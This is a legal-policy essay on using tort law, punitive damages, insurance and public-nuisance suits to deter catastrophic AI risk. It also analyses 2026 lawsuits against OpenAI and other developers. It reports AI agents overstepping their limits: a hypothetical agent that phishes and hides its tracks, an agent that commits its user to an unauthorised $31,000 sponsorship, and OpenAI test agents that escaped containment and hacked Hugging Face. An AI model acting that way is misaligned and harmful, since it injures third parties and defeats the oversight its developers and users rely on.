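In Weil's example, a company pays $20 million in punitive damages for $100,000 of harm, a ratio of 200 to 1. In the version with a one in ten chance of a near miss, the ratio is 2,000 to 1. Constitutional due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages, and Weil accepts that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, though he says some precedents support them. His scheme can't easily avoid conflict with this limit, because it relies on cases where the actual harm is tiny compared with the risk. A court could instead compare the award with the $2 billion of expected harm that the company imposed, which would make the ratio one to one, but it would then be relying on a jury's estimate of a disaster that never happened.

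Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs injured by AI could prove. Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to make up for compensatory damages that deter too little. He told AXRP that courts were unlikely to drop the requirement, so he looks mainly to legislatures. A statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies clear notice. But he admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

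Even a sympathetic legislature might object to giving $20 million in punitive damages to someone with $100,000 of injuries. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sending part of such damages to an AI safety fund.

### Can victims trace AI harm?

Suppose one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) and a third deploys it. Weil says a person harmed by the model could sue all three. Any company whose step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if they were negligent. In most states, he adds, a company that had to pay the whole award could seek contributions from the others. Such a case is far more manageable than a climate suit, because there are only three defendants and they probably have contracts with one another.

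The developer could still escape liability if nobody could show what it should have done differently. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to prevent this. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would also impose strict liability on frontier developers, and would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability.

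Foreseeability is a problem even when everyone knows which system caused the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses an agent whose user asked it to arrange a talk or some meetings at Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000, which the user had not chosen and the developer had not specifically foreseen. Weil says courts should ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, though he concedes that the doctrine is vague and judges will apply it inconsistently. Yao accepts that this test can establish a duty of care but says it does not settle how to divide the fault. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised.

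Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave no such log with the developer. If an attacker uses one to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier kind of release, since a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can record how people use it. Even with a log, the hospital would have to show that the attacker would have failed without that model. Boulder faces a similar question about whether competitors would have replaced Exxon's oil.

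Weil has argued that negligence makes causation harder to prove than strict liability does. A plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can follow what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Because courts tend to grant this leniency after strong evidence of carelessness, a plaintiff relying on strict liability might not receive it.

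Weil's own example of an untraceable harm poses a bigger problem for his contrast with climate. In it, Meta releases an open-weight model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI responds by moving faster and less carefully, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. Weil says it would not be plausible to hold Meta liable, and suggests that governments may need to regulate open-weight releases directly. Closed models can also push rivals to hurry. To the extent that AI risk comes from many companies putting pressure on one another, it resembles climate change more than a collision, but without a unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide that governments could tax.

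### Objections to making tort law the centrepiece

Weil wrote a reply to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who gave tort law a smaller role than he does. By his account, they saw it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. They doubted that it could handle very large harms, and worried that legal doctrine would change too slowly and that overconfident developers would ignore the threat of liability. Weil answers that punitive damages address the large harms, legislatures can announce the rules in advance, and insurance restrains overconfident developers.

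Weil adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, only earlier and with less information. This is partly right, but a regulator often needs a less exact estimate. It might require the same security measures whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% or 0.02%, whereas the punitive award he proposes would change tenfold.

Ramakrishnan has since added an argument based on insolvency. In the example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability alone, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to pick the safer one, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care and not hold it liable. Weil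 designed his punitive damages for this problem, but they help only if the more dangerous release is likely to produce a near miss first.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages companies from investigating their own models, because a test that reveals a danger can become evidence against them. This poses a difficulty for Weil, whose estimate of N relies on such tests. Juries could also consider risks the developer should have known about, but often nobody would have gathered the evidence they needed. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts must have the power to check that developers are looking for risks.

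The cost of insurance is another concern. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate much of the coverage that already exists, and that the people it is meant to protect could pay more for insurance than the added safety is worth to them.

### The nuclear alternative

Few scholars cite the climate suits as a precedent for AI plaintiffs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as the model instead. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe, and would have to carry insurance. They alone would be liable, which would prevent disputes over whether the developer, fine-tuner or deployer was responsible. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, model the risks and inspect developers, as they do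 with nuclear plants. A cap well above a developer's assets, backed by insurance, would increase what victims could recover, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Weil rejects the nuclear model, in which the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for accidents, because a cap leaves the worst risks with the public. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the extreme risks themselves.

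In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) prefers to cover uninsurable risks through a government indemnity programme that charges developers according to their risk. This would involve less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and make it clearer to developers which dangers to reduce. Trout also doubts that courts will find many smaller harms that reliably indicate uninsurable risk. But the programme depends on accurate pricing, so the government would face much the same estimation problem as Weil's juries.

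Weil does not think juries need to be accurate in every case. If their errors are not biased in one direction, he told AXRP, developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. But developers would pay too little on average, because bankruptcy limits what a company loses when an award is far too high, while the company keeps all the savings when an award is far too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that some scholars would limit or bar punitive damages, partly to preserve insurability, whereas Weil would expand them.

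### If no near miss comes first

Weil's punitive damages work only if smaller disasters are much more common than uninsurable ones. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, or $10 trillion if that loss is $10 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they can cover $100 billion, a tenth of the $1 trillion in the clinical-trial example.

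Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth. A capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, in which case there would be no earlier lawsuit. Some failures would also hurt nobody. If engineers caught a model trying to escape their control and shut it down in time, they would have excellent evidence of danger, but nobody would have an injury to sue over.

Weil acknowledges the problem, but points out that companies need only expect near-miss cases for the rule to deter them, and that a perfectly effective rule might never produce an award. Compulsory insurance would also help because developers would pay premiums before any accident, but it would cover only losses small enough to insure. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before AI systems are released, as the United States does for new drugs.

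## Two suits of November 2026 over the dangers of advanced AI

In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in looks much like the near-miss cases that Weil's proposal relies on, since it hurt one company and pointed to larger dangers. California sued OpenAI over it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked the same court to stop five developers from building AI more capable than they already had. Neither California nor the nonprofits are seeking the damages that Weil proposes.

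### California v. OpenAI

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment, according to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, without the safeguards it puts on its public models. He also alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

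Nobody seems to dispute whose agents caused the incident. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged it, Hugging Face published its findings, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated parts of it.

Bonta is suing for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance claim requires interference with a right shared by the public, so a single break-in at one company would be a weak basis for it. Bonta therefore alleges a pattern. He says OpenAI's agents also attacked or entered code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information, and OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number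 alone does not show how serious those incidents were, and Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details.

The unfair competition claim is largely about deception. OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, and Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies. He wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those profits would be hard to calculate because the models were experimental and OpenAI was not yet selling them. A court might have to estimate what the company saved by skipping precautions or gained by finishing its models sooner.

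OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. An oil company can use this kind of reply to contest causation, because other companies' emissions also warmed the planet, but OpenAI can't, because no other lab's agents were involved in this attack. The reply might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but courts do not treat normal practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them.

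### California's suit against the oil companies

Bonta had already brought a similar case in September 2023, when California sued Exxon, Shell, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, BP and their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. That suit also alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and adds claims of false advertising, damage to natural resources and failure to warn. In both cases the state accuses companies of hiding a danger they understood and seeks their profits.

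California alleges that the oil companies contributed to the harm by misleading the public for decades, which led people to burn more fuel. The agents, by contrast, would have broken into Hugging Face whatever OpenAI had told the public, unless honest disclosure would have led someone to stop the tests. OpenAI's statements therefore matter mainly to the unfair competition claim, where the state has to show only that they were likely to deceive people, not that anyone relied on them or suffered a loss.

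This makes the unfair competition claim easier to win, but it also means the penalty isn't tied to the harm. The statute allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large when a court counts every misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. But a developer that made few public promises could owe little, and less than one that published a great deal about safety, however dangerous its tests were.

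California has far stronger evidence of causation against OpenAI than against the oil companies. San Francisco and Oakland, which sued the same five companies earlier, alleged that together they had contributed around 11% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Litigating Catastrophe*, a note in the California Law Review. Other producers account for the remaining 89% or so, so California needs attribution studies and probably a generous test of causation. It needs neither against OpenAI, because the attack would not have happened without the company's agents.

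The oil case, however, is stronger on how much harm the public has already suffered. California has had the wildfires, droughts and heatwaves it describes in that case, whereas the known victims in the OpenAI case are a handful of organisations and the larger danger is still a prediction. Bonta warned at a press conference that agents could hack into the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). He can prove that OpenAI caused a fairly small harm, but he also has to persuade a judge that the risk of a much larger one is already a nuisance.

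California law helps him somewhat. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older houses, without proof that the paint in each house had poisoned a child. A hazard can be a public nuisance before it injures everyone it threatens. But the lead was already on the walls, whereas whether another OpenAI agent escapes depends on what the company does from now on. If its new safeguards work, OpenAI will argue that there is no nuisance left to abate.

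### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, the fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They name five practices that they consider unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement
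- building AI that matches people across most kinds of work, or far surpasses them
- deploying models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that may slip out of their developers' control

The plaintiffs base the case on the Unfair Competition Law and also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. Hetzscholdt reports that they want the court to bar the defendants from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of 12 November 2026. The order would also stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

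A judge would find this order hard to enforce. A new model can be better at mathematics and worse at writing, and there is no agreed test of whether it is more capable overall. If the court measured each company against its own best system, the freeze would also preserve the companies' current ranking, which the leader might mind less than the others.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly. These remarks help show that the companies foresaw the danger. They are weaker evidence of how large the danger is, and using them in court may discourage executives from sharing their estimates publicly.

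Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of safety problems but would find it much harder to justify a freeze. In his view, they mistake an incomplete understanding of AI systems for an inability to control them, though people also use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. The comparison is partly fair, but regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them, and the plaintiffs could reply that AI lacks such testing.

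This case is more like a climate suit than California's is, because of the number of defendants and the lack of a completed catastrophe. But every emitter contributes to the same warming, whereas a single developer's system might cause an AI catastrophe, and nobody can say in advance which developer's it will be. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Stopping one developer lowers it to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, so each company is responsible for a measurable part of the risk.

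That calculation assumes that the other four carry on as before. If they rush to win the stopped company's customers, the risks they pose rise and the benefit shrinks. A court would then have to decide what competitors would have done in the company's place, the same question that makes Exxon's responsibility so hard to judge. Suing all five developers reduces this problem, but other developers remain outside the case.

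No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so formal replies in both cases may not arrive until mid-December or later.

### Suing before the harm happens

To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged government surveillance because they feared that officials would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to guard against a speculative danger. Even a plaintiff who accepted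 Amodei's 25% estimate would struggle to meet that standard.

The federal rule does not bind state courts, which is one advantage of suing in San Francisco. California's Unfair Competition Law instead requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to show in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission, and the court held that this could be enough if the mission already existed and the spending was separate from the lawsuit. The four nonprofits will probably point to their own work on AI dangers. Even if that gives them standing, they still have to show that the danger justifies stopping five companies.

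Public nuisance has a stricter rule for private plaintiffs. California's Civil Code lets a private person sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to them, which courts generally take to mean a different kind of harm from what everyone else suffers. If a company blocks a road, a delayed driver cannot sue, but a shopkeeper whose only entrance is on that road probably can. Hugging Face could easily meet this test. But the rule is most likely to exclude private plaintiffs when the threatened harm is most widespread. A group worried about human extinction would have great difficulty meeting it, because extinction would injure everyone in much the same way.

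The special-injury rule does not apply to Bonta, because the Code lets authorised public officials act against a nuisance on the public's behalf. The nonprofits may be able to avoid the rule by using the Unfair Competition Law, which often lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, even if the plaintiff could not have enforced that law directly. It is unclear whether a court would allow this.

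### Would the suits make catastrophe less likely?

*Litigating Catastrophe* asks whether lawsuits over catastrophic risks reduce those risks, and compares suits over sea-level rise with suits over wildfires. It suggests considering whether regulation already addresses the risk, whether the defendant creates or reduces it, and whether the suit addresses its root cause. By these tests, the sea-level suits against oil companies probably help, while some wildfire suits probably make fires worse.

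The example behind this warning is prescribed burning. The US Forest Service lights small fires to clear dead wood that could feed a larger one, and sometimes one escapes. Courts usually protect the agency from negligence claims over how it fights an existing fire, but some have been more willing to hear claims over fires it lit. That gives officials a reason to burn less, which lets fuel build up. Studies of private landowners found that greater liability was associated with fewer escaped burns, but also with fewer burns overall. *Litigating Catastrophe* concludes that courts should rarely impose liability on those who are reducing a catastrophic risk.

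Existing regulation gives courts little reason to reject either AI suit. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress has not regulated the technology and that President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. State laws so far mostly require disclosure. Federal consumer regulators are investigating several of the companies, but these investigations do not set safety standards.

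It is harder to say whether OpenAI creates the risk or reduces it. The company looks like an oil producer because it builds the models. But the Hugging Face attack grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation, and developers need such evaluations to learn what their models can do. A test that escapes is like a prescribed burn that escapes. If a company is liable when a test goes wrong but not when it skips the test, it will run fewer tests. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry, that liability discourages developers from investigating their models.

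The comparison is not a full defence, because OpenAI creates the danger it is testing for and expects to profit from the result. Bonta is also challenging poor containment and monitoring, not testing itself. An order to contain tests properly would probably discourage testing less than a fixed penalty for every incident, especially if the company that looked hardest for incidents paid the most.

The nonprofits come closer to addressing the source of the danger, since they want to stop the growth in capabilities, while California is concerned with how one company tests its models. But the order they seek would cover only five developers. If those developers stopped and less careful rivals in China or elsewhere caught up, the world could end up with equally capable systems and weaker safeguards. If the freeze instead gave governments time to agree on rules, it could be very valuable. Which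 outcome is more likely depends mostly on international politics, which a judge in San Francisco is poorly placed to predict.

A third suit seems to fit the note's warning better. Its plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a CBS News report. If slowing down makes AI safer, holding the companies liable for agreeing to it would punish an attempt to reduce the risk. Developers could then be sued both for continuing and for agreeing to stop. A court-ordered freeze would at least avoid that conflict, because the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with competitors.

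Suits can also have effects before anyone wins. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. But Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, since the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI other reasons to stop.

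### Could federal law block these suits?

AI developers cannot yet make the argument that oil companies make from the Clean Air Act, because Congress has passed no comparable statute on AI safety. Their objection to applying state law across borders is also weaker. *International Paper v. Ouellette*, the paper mill case, allows claims under the law of the source state. Most of the developers in these suits have their headquarters in California, so for much of their conduct that state is California.

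The nonprofits' suit remains more vulnerable than Bonta's. An order freezing five of the leading developers would set AI policy for the whole country, and the defendants could adapt the oil companies' argument that one state's courts should not set national policy. A broad ruling against Boulder would strengthen that argument, but it would probably matter less to Bonta's case, which is about whether a San Francisco company contained its own experiments.

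Congress could change this by passing a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge such laws, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's tort law. After the November 2026 midterms, Swenson reports, the Democrats who won back Congress were stressing the need to regulate AI. A federal safety statute would give the nonprofits some of what they want, but it could also give the defendants a preemption defence.

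Weil advises lawmakers to prevent this by including savings clauses in AI statutes, which say that the new rules leave tort claims in place. The Clean Air Act's savings clauses helped Boulder in the Colorado Supreme Court. But such clauses do not always work. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal car safety statute said that complying with its standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still blocked her claim, 5–4, because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. An AI regulator that let developers choose among several safety measures could create the same conflict, so Congress would do better to add that its requirements are a minimum and that courts may expect more.
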